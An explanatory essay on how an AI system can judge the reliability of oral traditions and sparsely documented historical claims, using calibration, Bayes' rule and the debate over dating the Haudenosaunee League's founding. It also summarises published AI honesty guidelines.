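# How an honest AI system should weigh oral tradition and sparsely documented knowledge

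## Oral tradition, thin records and calibrated honesty

Oral tradition is the passing of messages by word of mouth from one generation to the next. The term also covers the messages themselves, such as genealogies, origin stories, songs, laws and proverbs. For most of the human past, and in large parts of the world until recently, people kept no written records, so historians of those times depend on what descendants tell. But a story can change at every telling, and historians can't compare it with the original.

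Anyone who asks a language model about such a past now faces the same difficulty. A language model is a computer program that has learned to write answers from very large amounts of text. Its answer may present the story as fact or dismiss it as legend. An honest system should aim to indicate who tells the story and roughly how likely it is to be true, which is harder to do well.

### Tradition, memory and rumour

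Historians owe much of their vocabulary for oral tradition to Jan Vansina (1929–2017), a Belgian historian of Africa who turned the study of oral sources into a method. His shortest definition, in the chapter *La tradition orale et sa méthodologie*, is testimony that one generation transmits verbally to the next. His book *Oral Tradition as History* (1985) gives a fuller definition, and Paul Mbakwe (2009) sets out its conditions in a review of the same title. The message must be oral, meaning spoken, sung or called out on musical instruments. It must come from before the present generation and have been passed on by word of mouth for at least a generation. It need not be a story or be about the past, so a prayer that children learn by heart qualifies.

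Some scholars define oral tradition more broadly. The encyclopedia article *Oral Traditions* includes any knowledge that people regularly pass on verbally between generations, which would cover a recipe. Vansina's definition is more useful for judging claims about the past because it focuses on a message that somebody could have got right or wrong.

An invented case helps to distinguish oral tradition from eyewitness testimony and rumour. In 1850 a river floods and a village moves uphill. A woman who escaped the water describes it the next day, which is eyewitness testimony. Vansina called such accounts the fountainhead of all history, but he did not think they were free of distortion. As Mbakwe summarises the point, people tend to report what they expected to see. In the next valley, the news becomes rumour when people who saw nothing pass it along because it is sensational. Most false rumours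 die out when what they predicted fails to happen, but those that nobody contradicts survive. Vansina thought that a tradition based on a rumour is better evidence of what people were thinking than of what happened.

If a schoolteacher had written down the woman's memories in 1890, they would be oral history, which is the recorded memories of people who lived through the events they describe. When her great-grandchildren tell the story in 1930, it is oral tradition. A report can move through several of these categories over time, and a listener in 1930 may be unable to tell whether the story began with the woman on the riverbank or with the gossip in the next valley.

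A thinly documented claim is one that very few written records support, often only one. Thin documentation and oral transmission are separate properties. A medieval battle that a single chronicler mentions is thinly documented even if the chronicler saw it. The epic of Sundiata, the founder of the Mali Empire, is an oral tradition that collectors have published in many versions, so the tradition certainly exists, even if the events in it are uncertain. A claim often has both properties, because many traditions were written down only once.

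### From an event to a model's answer

The village's story could reach a language model like this. The woman tells her sister about the flood, and her children and grandchildren retell it for eighty years. In 1930 a district officer has to settle a boundary between two villages. He asks an elder why his people claim the old riverbank, an interpreter puts the reply into English, and the officer writes three lines in a report. A historian quotes the three lines in a 1968 book. Someone summarizes the chapter for an online encyclopedia, and other websites copy the summary. A company includes those pages in the text it uses to train a model, and a user asks the model why the village stands where it does.

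Every person in this sequence made choices. The officer wanted to know about land, so he recorded an answer about land and left out the song that went with it. The interpreter had to decide whether "the water ate the houses" described a flood or was a stock phrase for any disaster. Mbakwe notes that Vansina distinguished a message's literal meaning from its intended meaning, and that the latter is often obvious to the community but much less so to an outsider. The encyclopedia's contributor, short of space, cut the words "according to an elder", so the reader sees a plain statement about 1850 with no sign that it came from oral testimony.

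Vansina was concerned with the step from speech to paper. An old charter is already a document when a historian opens it, but a tradition becomes one only when a historian or district officer writes it down. Before any analysis of content, Vansina therefore asked how the text relates to the recorded performance and how that performance relates to the tradition as a whole. The historian has to settle authorship, authenticity, place and time at each of these stages. A fieldworker can at least try to do so by asking the elder to tell the story again or by asking his neighbours what they make of it.

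A language model learns about an oral tradition from text at the end of a chain of retellings, rather than from a performance. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers so that the model predicts this text better, and the link between a statement and the page it came from is usually lost. A model with a search tool can find the page again, but the page is still an indirect account, such as an encyclopedia's summary of a book that quotes an officer who relied on an interpreter. Models' performance on this kind of material can be measured, and it is worse where records are few.

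### Credence, calibration and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence in a set of claims and the share of those claims that turn out true. Suppose a system gives a credence of 70% to each of 200 claims about the past. If 140 of them are true, it is calibrated at that level. If 100 are true, it is overconfident, and if 180 are true, it is underconfident, which is also a fault.

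A system can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40% of the claims in a collection are true, a system that gives every claim a 40% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the true claims from the false ones. Good overall calibration can also hide errors about one kind of claim. For example, a system might assign 80% confidence to 1,000 claims, of which 900 rest on plentiful documents and 100 on oral tradition. If 756 of the documented claims and 44 of the oral ones are true, the total is 800 and the calibration looks perfect. Yet the system was slightly too cautious about the documented claims (84% true) and badly overconfident about the oral ones (44% true). The total could just as easily hide the opposite pattern, in which the system doubts oral sources too much. Testing whether a system treats oral tradition properly therefore requires scoring those claims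 separately.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the invented case, the claim is that a flood drove the village uphill, and the evidence is the elder's story. Suppose a historian who knows the region puts the odds of the claim at 1 to 4, a credence of 20%, before hearing any story. Suppose also that a village that fled a flood would tell such a story 60% of the time, and one that moved for another reason would tell it 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, a credence of 60%.

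Counting villages gives the same result. Of 100 such villages, 20 fled a flood, and 12 of those tell the story. Of the 80 that did not, 8 also tell it. The story is therefore true for 12 of the 20 villages that tell it.

In practice, people mostly argue about the 10%, the chance of hearing the story if the event never happened. The elder was speaking to an official who was about to draw a boundary, and a story of fleeing the old riverbank supports a claim to it. If that motive raises the 10% to 30%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the credence is 33%. These percentages are judgments, since nobody has measured them for villages and floods. Writing them down lets two people who disagree about the story see which number they disagree about.

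### What honesty requires

Honesty makes at least three demands on a system that answers such a question, and an answer can meet one while failing another.

An honest AI system should not assert what it disbelieves. If it thinks there is a 33% chance that the flood happened, but tells the user that it did because the user plainly hopes so, it has lied in the ordinary sense, or come as close to lying as a program can.

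An honest AI system should not overstate its confidence. If it is 60% confident that a village moved in 1850 after a flood, saying "The village moved in 1850 after a flood" is not a lie, since the system thinks the claim is more likely true than false. But the user will end up far more than 60% confident. The exact year makes this worse, because readers take precision as a sign that somebody looked it up.

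An honest AI system should also avoid misrepresenting where a claim comes from. "Historians have established that the village probably moved after a flood" expresses about the right confidence but misstates the source, which is one historian who reprinted three lines by one officer. "The villagers say that a flood drove them uphill" also misstates the source, though less obviously, because one elder said so in 1930, through an interpreter, and villagers today may not say the same. This third demand matters more for oral tradition than elsewhere, because users often cannot look the claim up and must judge it mostly by who told it to whom.

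### What the developers ask of their models

Two leading developers publish the standards they train their models to follow. Fortune (2026) reported in January on Anthropic's new constitution for its model Claude, which replaced a 2023 list of principles taken from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic treats honesty as nearly a hard constraint, the constitution's term for an absolute limit such as the one on help with bioweapons. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It should also be calibrated about its own confidence. The rule on framing implicitly covers the use of sources, since reporting the officer's three lines as what historians have established would create a false impression.

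OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. A revision on October 29, 2026 organized the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that an August update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That bears directly on oral tradition, since people tend to ask questions like "Why did the flood of 1850 drive the village uphill?" without first asking whether there was a flood.

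An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives more detail. It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. It asks the model to voice uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit as the stakes rise, so a land claim calls for more care than a pub quiz. It prefers ordinary phrases to percentages unless someone asks for numbers, and one phrase on its list, "If my sources are correct", suits a single thin record well. Giving 127 as the number of large animal species lost in the last ice age breaks the rules, but "over 100" is acceptable. The guidance on sources comes mostly through examples. In one, a sample answer about the population of Paraguay names both the website that published the figure and the United Nations data behind it.

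In the same version, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but when to hedge depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, which the ranking doesn't specify. If the outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, a system that maximizes its expected score should stay silent below a credence of 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and answer flatly above that. It would hedge about the flood, at 60%. If the last score is −2 instead, which still fits OpenAI's ranking, a flat answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one at every credence above 50%, so the system would have no reason to hedge.

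Some of this older wording may no longer apply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the October revision drops most of the style rules. OpenAI's stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models should exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. He mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. One difficult case is a village's account of its own past, known from three lines that an official wrote for his own purposes. Neither company has published a rule for how much to believe such an account.

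## Separating the story, its age and the event

A user who asks whether the village's flood tradition is reliable seems to want one answer, but the question covers four claims:

1. The community tells the story.
2. The story is old.
3. The story refers to a particular event.
4. The event happened as told.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. All the villagers may tell a story that a schoolteacher made up in 1925. The story may be centuries old but describe no particular flood, just as a proverb about thin ice describes no particular pond. Or the villagers may remember a real flood in 1850 but wrongly believe it made the village move, when the village moved ten years later to escape a tax collector.

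Each claim also needs different evidence. Listening to people shows whether they tell a story. Learning its age requires earlier recordings, connecting it with an event requires a date or a place, and checking what happened requires a source outside the story. A system therefore needs a separate credence for each of the four claims, and in the case of the Haudenosaunee League these credences differ widely.

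### The League and the eclipse

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, are a confederacy of nations in what is now upstate New York. The original five were the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca, and the Tuscarora joined in the early 1700s. According to Haudenosaunee tradition, the five were at war until the Peacemaker, Deganawida, brought them a law of peace. He and his ally Hiawatha won over Adodarho, a terrifying Onondaga whose name became the title of the League's presiding officer. In some tellings, the Senecas refused to join until the sun went dark.

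Mann and Fields (1997), in *A Sign in the Sky*, used that darkness to date the founding to the afternoon of August 31, 1142. Eclipses appeal to historians because traditions usually give the order of events without dates. The historian David Henige explained in *Day was of sudden turned into night* (1976) that a few securely dated eclipses would help date the events around them.

The eclipse story that Mann and Fields relied on came from George Nash, a Keeper (their word for a Haudenosaunee oral historian). Nash told it to Ray Fadden, a Mohawk, and the historian Paul Wallace printed it in 1948. In the story, the Senecas were thinking over the Peacemaker's offer when the sun went out. Nash gave the season only roughly, as a time of grass that was "knee high, I think", or of ripening corn. Mann and Fields took this to mean early July or the weeks around the end of August. They placed the council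 at Ganondagan, near modern Victor, New York, and argued that the Haudenosaunee debated public business in the afternoon.

Fields then went through the 2,800 eclipses between the years 500 and 1700. Thirty-eight total or annular ones crossed a box around New York, 21 of those fell in summer, and six would have been striking at Ganondagan. Only the 1142 eclipse was both total and in the afternoon, with three and a half minutes of darkness.

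This search is not evidence that an eclipse took place at the founding. Searching 1,200 years of eclipses was almost bound to produce a best candidate whether or not the story is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The search can only help someone who already believes in the eclipse to choose among dates. The day is also in doubt. The eclipse fell on August 22 in the Julian calendar, which Mann and Fields converted to August 31 in the Gregorian, but the two calendars differed by seven days in the twelfth century, which gives August 29. *The Peacemaker as an Astronomer* (2017), a column in Indian Time, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Akwesasne, withdraws August 31 in favour of August 22. It also considers an eclipse in 909 as an alternative to the one in 1142.

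### How old is the eclipse story?

Henige (1999), in *Can a Myth Be Astronomically Dated?*, replied that nobody has shown the eclipse story to be old. It first appeared in print in William Canfield's *The Legends of the Iroquois* (1902). Canfield credited it to Cornplanter, a Seneca leader who had died in the 1830s, but he worked from someone else's notes and did not identify what he added. His version is also a different story, in which the eclipse interrupts a fight over kidnappings and neither the Peacemaker nor Hiawatha appears.

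Henige then went through the earlier accounts. In 1801 the Mohawk leader Joseph Brant described the League's founding without an eclipse. So did Joshua Clark and Henry Schoolcraft in the 1840s, a chief who addressed the Six Nations' General Council in 1870, and Ely Parker, a Seneca. A committee of chiefs dictated a long version in 1900, and one of its members, John Gibson, gave a much longer one, of more than 700 printed pages, in 1912. Neither includes an eclipse, although Gibson included several other wonders. Tellers can omit things for many reasons, but it is hard to see why so many would leave out the sign that completed the League.

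Henige suggests the story may come from the total eclipse of 1806. Cornplanter's half-brother, the prophet Handsome Lake, was then leading a religious revival, and Cornplanter could have moved the recent eclipse back to the time of the founding. Henige admits he cannot demonstrate this.

Mann and Fields set aside some early Native writers, such as David Cusick, because the Haudenosaunee had not recognised them as Keepers. That is a fair reason to prefer other tellers, but the difficulty remains because Mann and Fields accept the chiefs of 1900 and Gibson as Keepers. Henige also goes further than his evidence when he concludes that the whole founding tradition is a routine origin myth, like that of Romulus and Remus. The late arrival of one episode is a good reason to doubt that episode, but a much weaker reason to doubt the rest. Henige also notes that calling an account a myth does not make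 it untrue.

### Other ways to date the League

Mann and Fields also counted officeholders. Mohawk informants had told a historian in 1971 that the Adodarho of 1534, when the French explorer Jacques Cartier arrived, was the thirty-third. Mann and Fields borrowed average terms from European monarchs (19.9 years), US Supreme Court justices (15.6) and popes (8.36). Even the shortest of these averages puts the founding between 1134 and 1384, too early for the rival eclipse of 1451. But another of their informants, the Mohawk chief Jake Swamp, counted 145 Adodarhos up to 1994. As Henige points out, that leaves 112 for the years since Cartier, or about four years each, and thirty-three terms of four years reach back only to about 1400. Clark had written in 1849 that the current holder was the thirteenth, fourteenth or fifteenth, and nobody can date the founding from counts that differ this much.

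Each side has some archaeological evidence. Mann and Fields point to maize farming, palisaded villages and signs of cannibalism between about 1000 and 1300, all of which appear in the tradition. They add that the founding story mentions no Europeans, except perhaps in a prophecy. Henige answers that fortification grew heavier after about 1450, which suggests that the wars the League ended came later. Dean Snow, an archaeologist, looked for eclipses between 1350 and 1550 and slightly preferred the one in 1451 to the one in 1536. Henige objects that this method helps only people who have already chosen a range of dates.

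In *A New Approach to Dating the League of the Iroquois* (2001), Kuhn and Sempowski dated the confederacy without using the eclipse. They measured 15 chemical elements in pottery and smoking pipes to find out where the objects were made. Pipes from Mohawk country first appear at Seneca sites between about 1590 and 1605. Because smoking was part of Iroquois diplomacy, Kuhn and Sempowski infer that the five nations completed their confederacy then. The pipes are good evidence of contact between the Mohawk and the Seneca, but weaker evidence of a political union, since pipes can also travel as gifts or loot.

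Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the founding. Jake Thomas, a Cayuga chief, told Mann and Fields that the elders thought it took 100 to 120 years to bring the nations together. A scholar who dates the first alliance to 1480 and one who dates the last nation's entry to 1600 could therefore both be right. But a process of that length can't explain dates as far apart as 1142 and 1600.

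The tellers are often more cautious than the scholars about the League's age. Brant said only that the League began a considerable time before Europeans arrived, and nearly two centuries later Ray Fadden's son John said much the same. The Oneida Nation's *Creation of the Iroquois League* (2016) calls the League's age "difficult to determine". Tellers who do give dates range from more than three thousand years ago to the period of European settlement. One interpreter, Ephraim Webster, is recorded as giving both two generations before white traders came and some time after 1600. A founding before European contact is therefore much more credible than any particular year.

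The table gives two invented readers' credences for the eclipse story. Each figure after the first assumes that the claims above it are true, so multiplying the figures in a column gives the chance that all four claims are true.

| Claim | Sceptical reader | Sympathetic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee tellers tell of an eclipse at the founding | 99% | 99% |
| The story is older than 1806 | 30% | 80% |
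| It refers to the eclipse of 1142 | 30% | 60% |
| That eclipse won over the Senecas | 70% | 80% |
| All four | 6% | 38% |

Even the sympathetic reader ends up below 50%. The two readers disagree most about the story's age, so an earlier manuscript would do more to settle their argument than better astronomy would.

### Verdicts on all oral tradition at once

Some scholars have tried to settle such cases in advance by ruling on oral tradition as a whole. *The Debate over the Trustworthiness of Oral Traditional History* (1968), by the American folklorist Richard Dorson, traces their dispute back to Euhemerus, a Greek writer of the fourth century BC who argued that the gods of myth were historical heroes. The North American dispute grew out of a 1914 article in which the anthropologists John Swanton and Roland Dixon used migration legends to reconstruct the early movements of Native American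 peoples. The anthropologist Robert Lowie replied in 1915 that oral traditions had no "historical value whatsoever under any conditions whatsoever". He defended this view in a December 1916 address to the American Folklore Society, which the society's journal published the next year.

Lowie started from the premise that people are not authorities on their own past. A psychologist who wants to know somebody's reaction time measures it instead of asking. That is a good argument for measuring where possible, but nobody can repeat a past migration to measure it. Alexander Goldenweiser, who took the other side, answered that poor evidence is still evidence, and is more valuable when there is no other. He argued that a court should hear a woman who saw a streetcar accident even if she believes in ghosts.

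Lowie also thought that people without writing could not tell important events from trivial ones. The Nez Perce, for instance, had a seriously mistaken account of how they got horses, and the Assiniboine connected the horse with a creation myth. These are real failures, but other traditions may be more reliable. Swanton said that in the cases he could check, other evidence confirmed the tradition nine times out of ten, though his figure is rough and those cases may not be typical.

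Lowie attributed correct migration legends to luck, since a guesser has one chance in four of naming the right direction. This is a reasonable objection to a single legend, because people who remember are at most four times as likely to name the right direction as people who guess. But the objection weakens quickly as the number of correct legends grows. If ten peoples each guessed among four directions, the chance that nine or more would be right is about 3 in 100,000.

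His argument was stronger for stories of wars and quarrels. Many sound possible, yet collectors find the same story among several peoples. Such a story probably spread from one people to another, so a listener should doubt that it refers to the particular war its tellers have in mind. But if only one people tells a story, the fact that it involves a quarrel is no reason to doubt it.

Lord Raglan, a British writer on myth, reached Lowie's conclusion independently in *The Hero* (1937). He held that people without writing have no chronology for events before their fathers' lifetimes, and that no historical truth survives in a tradition after about 150 years. He also argued that famous heroes share one mythical life story, which came from ritual, and asked why a narrative that is partly fiction should not be entirely fiction.

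Tellers often add fiction to real events. Hector and Nora Chadwick, who surveyed heroic literature across the world, gave the example of Marko Kraljević, a Serbian ruler who died in the 1390s and marries a fairy in the songs about him. In 1946 people in Menominee, Michigan, told Dorson about a lynching there in 1881, after which every member of the mob supposedly died a violent or mysterious death. In 1959 he heard almost the same tale about a lynching in northern California in 1901. Both lynchings happened, but the curse looks like a stock plot that tellers added.

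Raglan's own method also shows why it matters which claim a critic is attacking. There was a tradition that treasure was buried in the Ribble valley in Lancashire, and in 1840 a Viking hoard was found there. The folklorist Laurence Gomme connected it with a Danish raid in 911. Raglan called the story demonstrably untrue because he attributed more than a third of the coins to Canute, who became king a century later. Numismatists now attribute those coins to a different Cnut, who ruled in Northumbria around 900. But even if Raglan had been right about the coins, he would have refuted only Gomme's link to the raid, not the tradition that treasure was buried in the valley.

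Two anthropologists who worked in West Africa raised a different objection. Meyer Fortes found that the Tallensi, in what is now Ghana, thought of time as a repeating cycle and did not connect its passage with cumulative change. Paul Bohannan reported that the genealogies of the Tiv of Nigeria match the current political structure, and that the incidents in their stories cluster around recurring situations, such as the splitting and joining of lineage territories. On this view, "Ade and Bako were brothers" may mean that two groups are equals today, so proof that Ade and Bako never lived would not show that the Tiv were wrong. Fortes and Bohannan are persuasive about these societies, but their findings don't necessarily apply to people who track events in sequence.

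### Dorson's criteria

Dorson concluded that scholars should avoid blanket judgments and that they had posed the question badly. He thought the issue was more about what a society accepts as its history than about whether a story is fact or fiction. He also noticed that scholars from different disciplines had hardly spoken to one another. For example, Raglan did not learn of Lowie's paper until 1960.

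He still thought that historians could look for real events in traditions, and he listed what counts in a tradition's favour:

- support from archaeology, ethnology, history, geography, linguistics or physical anthropology
- memory aids, such as the Haudenosaunee's wampum belts
- professional chroniclers
- tellers who have stayed in the same place
- little self-glorification and few stock folktale elements, or a historian who has allowed for them

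Dorson conceded that critics had attacked each of these separately, but held that they carry weight in combination. The item on professionals is the most open to dispute. The folklorist Sidney Hartland distrusted histories controlled by a closed body of specialists and preferred stories that anyone could hear and correct. Ralph Piddington, who wrote on Polynesia, shared Hartland's suspicion of aristocratic histories but thought unchecked popular ones were even worse. Dorson himself was not always strict, and suggested that tradition could lead historians to Troy "or even, with Plato as tradition-bearer, to the lost Atlantis".

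The criteria also work better on single episodes than on whole traditions. The League's founding story does well on memory aids and trained tellers, but those strengths don't make the eclipse more credible if it entered the story after 1806.

### Vansina's procedure

Jan Vansina's method examines one tradition at a time. In the original 1961 version, as summarised in Thomas Spear's *Oral Traditions: Whose History* (1981), the historian collects the traditions, traces their transmission chains, compares variants and removes obvious bias and falsification. What remains should then serve as a written document would. Vansina often revised the method. In the preface to his 1985 book, he has the historian start with how a performance became a text, then study the text's social setting and its place in the culture, then consider it as something people had to remember, and only then judge its historical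 value.

Applying the procedure to Nash's account of the eclipse reveals problems early. At the stage of performance, the historian asks who was speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Nash spoke to Fadden, but the published account gives no date or setting. Wallace recorded the text at third hand and did not claim it was infallible. Fortunately, the words "I think" survived, marking the season as a guess.

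Next, the historian has to identify the genre of the message and what its conventions mean. Mann and Fields themselves stress that signs in the sky establish the Peacemaker's authority throughout the League tradition. A darkened sun may be another such sign, which tellers would have had a reason to include whether or not an eclipse happened.

What telling a story does for people now is a separate question. Henige argues that the founding story strengthened the League under pressure from white settlers. Vansina thought that a society's structure also affects which histories it keeps. Rwanda, a stable kingdom, had many family and local histories, while neighbouring Burundi, whose government was more fluid, had few. Memory comes last, because asking how well people remembered a sentence is pointless until we know what they meant by it.

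### Genre and what a sentence asserts

In a king list or genealogy, "A was followed by B" means that B was A's legitimate successor. It may not show how long either ruled or whether someone else ruled between them. When Piddington compared genealogies from the Polynesian islands of Mangaia and Rarotonga, people from the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries appeared as contemporaries. The Māori scholar Te Rangi Hiroa suggested that the Mangaians had left out two centuries of subjection. If he was right, the list was a statement about rank, and a historian who multiplies the number of names by the average length of a reign will get the wrong date.

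Epics and sagas contain speeches that no one could have taken down. In one Icelandic saga, a man lays his fist on the table and asks a bullying chieftain what kind of death it could cause. The chieftain agrees that he wouldn't like to die that way and gives up his seat. Knut Liestøl, a Norwegian folklorist, took such dialogue as a sign of skilled oral history, while Peter Hallberg found it too polished to be real talk. An AI system that quotes the exchange should not present it as a transcript, though people may well have remembered the chieftain as a coward. Theodore Andersson added that the sagas would not necessarily be accurate even if they did come from oral tradition, so a story's age and its truth need separate evidence.

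Origin stories often describe physical acts that stand for something else. A Māori song praises the ancestor Kupe for severing the land so that certain islands stood apart. Te Rangi Hiroa read this as a poetic way of saying that Kupe was the first to sail between them. Piddington asked how anyone could be sure of the inner meaning, since some older Māori believed that two other islands really were Kupe's daughters, turned to stone. The song alone doesn't show whether the poetic reading is right, so an AI system should be much less confident that it refers to a voyage than that people sang it.

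The same problem has caused harm in the study of African history. Spear notes that many stories of migration record a transfer of identity or ideology, and that "conquest" often stands for two peoples mixing their political institutions. Earlier historians took the conquests literally. This reading, combined with European racism, led to the "Hamitic hypothesis", which credited invading white herders with founding every African state.

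Family accounts usually make more literal claims about named people, though their tellers also borrow from folktales. Liestøl studied a Norwegian family's story about an ancestor, Knut Skraddar, and found eleven groups of three in fourteen pages. In one, a horse tries three times to pull his coffin, which sounds like a fairy tale. Yet records confirm that Knut had at least three sons, that one of them had three sons in turn, and that three children once divided the farm. A familiar pattern is a reason for caution, but it can still match what happened.

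### When one confidence covers all four claims

A model that learns about the League from reference works and popular science will find disputed, contradictory reconstructions of its founding stated as fact. AirSpace, a Smithsonian podcast, presents the eclipse of 1142 as the sign the Senecas needed and calls 1142 "the more accurate date". An EBSCO reference article puts the founding in the sixteenth century and gives the Peacemaker's life as about 1550 to 1600.

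Other pages express doubt about the wrong thing, or leave out where a date comes from. Syracuse University's *How a Solar Eclipse Helped the Haudenosaunee Confederacy* lists 909, 1142 and 1451 as possible years and says that the exact one is unknown. A reader will conclude that only the year is in doubt, but the weakest point is whether the eclipse belongs to the old tradition. *Legend of the Founding of the Iroquois League* (2026), a teaching page, reprints a telling by the Onondaga chief John Buck under a note that the events likely occurred in the 1400s or 1500s. It doesn't say that those dates come from historians. According to Henige, Buck himself said in 1887 that the League formed while the English, Dutch and French were settling New York.

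A system that assigns one level of confidence to all this can err in either direction. Its near-certainty that the Haudenosaunee tell a founding story may raise its confidence in the 1142 date. Or it may find the eclipse doubtful and call the League's whole tradition a legend, which is roughly Lowie's mistake.

An overall calibration test could miss both errors. Suppose a system gives 60% to each of the four claims about each of 100 traditions. Communities tell 98 of the stories, 70 are old, 45 refer to a particular event and 27 of those events happened as told. That makes 240 true claims out of 400, or 60%, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. But its 60% is far too low for whether communities tell the stories, and more than twice the true rate for whether the events happened as told.

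A single number also makes it hard to learn from new evidence. If somebody found the eclipse story in a manuscript from 1790, Henige's explanation that it came from the eclipse of 1806 would fail. An AI system should then be much more confident that the story is old, but it would have no more reason than before to favour 1142 over 1451.

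## What survives repeated retelling

An old story can have changed over time. The elder who told the district officer about the flood lived about three generations after it, and the chiefs who in 1900 dictated the story of the League's founding lived at least ten generations after that event. Tellers keep some kinds of detail much better than others. Historians know this mostly because people have occasionally written down the same tradition twice, many years apart.

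### Genealogies that follow politics

Gonja was a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, when the British were taking control of it, people there said that its founder, Ndewura Jakpa, had seven sons and had made each of them ruler of a division. The kingdom had seven divisions at the time, but it soon lost two. One merged into a neighbour because its rulers had supported an invader, and the other disappeared when the British moved a boundary. Sixty years later, people said that Jakpa had five sons.

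Jack Goody and Ian Watt, who reported the case in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), argued that people without writing keep adjusting the past to fit the present, and don't notice because they have no earlier copy to compare. This could have happened in Gonja without anyone lying. The chiefs of the divisions took turns as king, and the list of sons explained who was eligible, so a son without a division no longer served that purpose. The collectors may have asked different people, which could account for some of the change. But the two sons missing from the later list had founded the two divisions that no longer existed, which is hard to attribute to chance.

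The genealogies of the Tiv of Nigeria also match their politics. Early British officials wrote down what Tiv elders told them about their genealogies, to help decide lawsuits. Forty years later, when the anthropologists Laura and Paul Bohannan arrived, officials were still using these lists and the Tiv were protesting that they were wrong. But the lists show only what the Tiv said when the officials asked, and earlier tellers had presumably been making adjustments too. An AI system that finds an old written genealogy and a newer oral one should give the date of each, and should not assume that the written one is correct.

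An ancestor in a genealogy who supports somebody's claim to land or office today may have been included for that reason. Names that support nobody's claim are better evidence, because tellers had less reason to invent them.

### Lists of kings

Historians have often dated a kingdom by counting its kings and multiplying by the length of an average generation. David Henige, the critic of the 1142 eclipse dating, compared several hundred dynasties in *The Chronology of Oral Tradition* (1974) and showed that this method can produce large errors. Thrones seldom pass from father to son for many generations in a row. When a king list shows such a run, tellers have probably turned brothers and cousins into fathers and sons. Suppose nine kings were three sets of three brothers, with one set in each generation. At 30 years per generation, they cover about 90 years. If tellers remember each king as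 the son of the one before, they seem to cover 270.

Herodotus traced Leonidas, the Spartan king who died at Thermopylae in 480 BC, back to Heracles through twenty generations of fathers and sons. Later Greeks treated most of those names as a list of kings. But Leonidas had succeeded a half-brother, and in the better-recorded century or so after his death, his family's throne went to a brother twice and to a cousin once.

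Lists also shrink, and historians call this telescoping. Both tellers and writers leave out usurpers, losers and kings without descendants. The king list in Seti I's temple at Abydos, in Egypt, omits Hatshepsut and Akhenaten, who both left plenty of monuments. The two centuries of subjection that the Mangaians may have dropped would be an oral example. A list can be too long in one part and too short in another, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

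Vansina noticed that people usually know a lot about the last few generations and about their origins, but very little about the time between. He called this the floating gap, because it moves forward as people die. Among the Tio, who live near the Congo River, detailed memory in about 1880 reached back to about 1800. By 1960 it reached back only to about 1880. An event of 1840 was family history for the earlier Tio, but by 1960 it had either been forgotten or become part of the origin stories. A claim about something three generations before the recording therefore deserves more initial confidence than one about something eight generations before. A founder who seems to have lived just before the oldest remembered grandparents may have lived centuries earlier.

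### Events retold as moral tales

Tellers can keep an event but change its meaning. Dorson asked about the Menominee lynching of 1881 only sixty-five years after it happened. According to *The Debate over the Trustworthiness of Oral Traditional History*, the townspeople agreed on the outline, and over a number of interviews Dorson pieced together accounts of a dozen strange deaths among the mob, in which men burned, drowned or fell into machinery. In Catholic tellings, a priest warned the lynchers of their fate as they dragged the bodies down the main street. In a similar story from California, one man walked in front of a train and another developed throat cancer.

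Many of these deaths may be real. A man of 25 in 1881 would have been 90 by 1946, so nearly everyone in the mob had died by then, and some may have died in accidents at work, since Menominee was a sawmill town. To produce the story of a curse, tellers only had to remember the gruesome deaths and forget the ordinary ones. A historian could therefore confirm every death in the story and still be wrong to believe in the curse.

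Other tellers bring in whole episodes from elsewhere. In a Scottish account from the 1870s, a young Highlander captured at the battle of Culloden in 1746 fights a British champion for his fellow prisoners' lives, while the Duke of Cumberland bets on the result. Historians know of no such duel. In a Gaelic story, a laird fleeing the same battle kills an Englishman and cuts off his legs to get his boots. That episode belongs to a comic folktale about a man-eating calf, which Dorson also collected from a lobsterman in Maine. The battle is as well documented as any in Scotland, but those records are not evidence that the laird took the boots.

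Communities also choose what to drop. In 1881 the collector W. S. Lach-Szyrma reported that people in the west of England still told stories about Oliver Cromwell, but he found none about the Cornish rebellion of 1549 against Protestant reform. He suspected that Methodist miners did not want to tell their children which side their ancestors had taken.

The Norwegian folklorist Liestøl thought that retelling adds dialogue and detail to a thin story but removes characters and incidents from a rich one until only a simple plot remains. If he was right, a vivid account is no more likely than a bare one to come from an eyewitness.

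### Retelling in the laboratory

Field cases show that stories change, but not how fast. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett tried to observe the changes as they happened. He gave somebody a short text, took it away, asked for a written version fifteen to thirty minutes later, and gave that version to the next person. This method, called serial reproduction, works like the telephone game. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a young man joins a war party of ghosts and dies at sunrise. Bartlett's English readers made it shorter and more logical. One of them turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts", according to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024). Once the story had reached a conventional form, later readers changed it much less.

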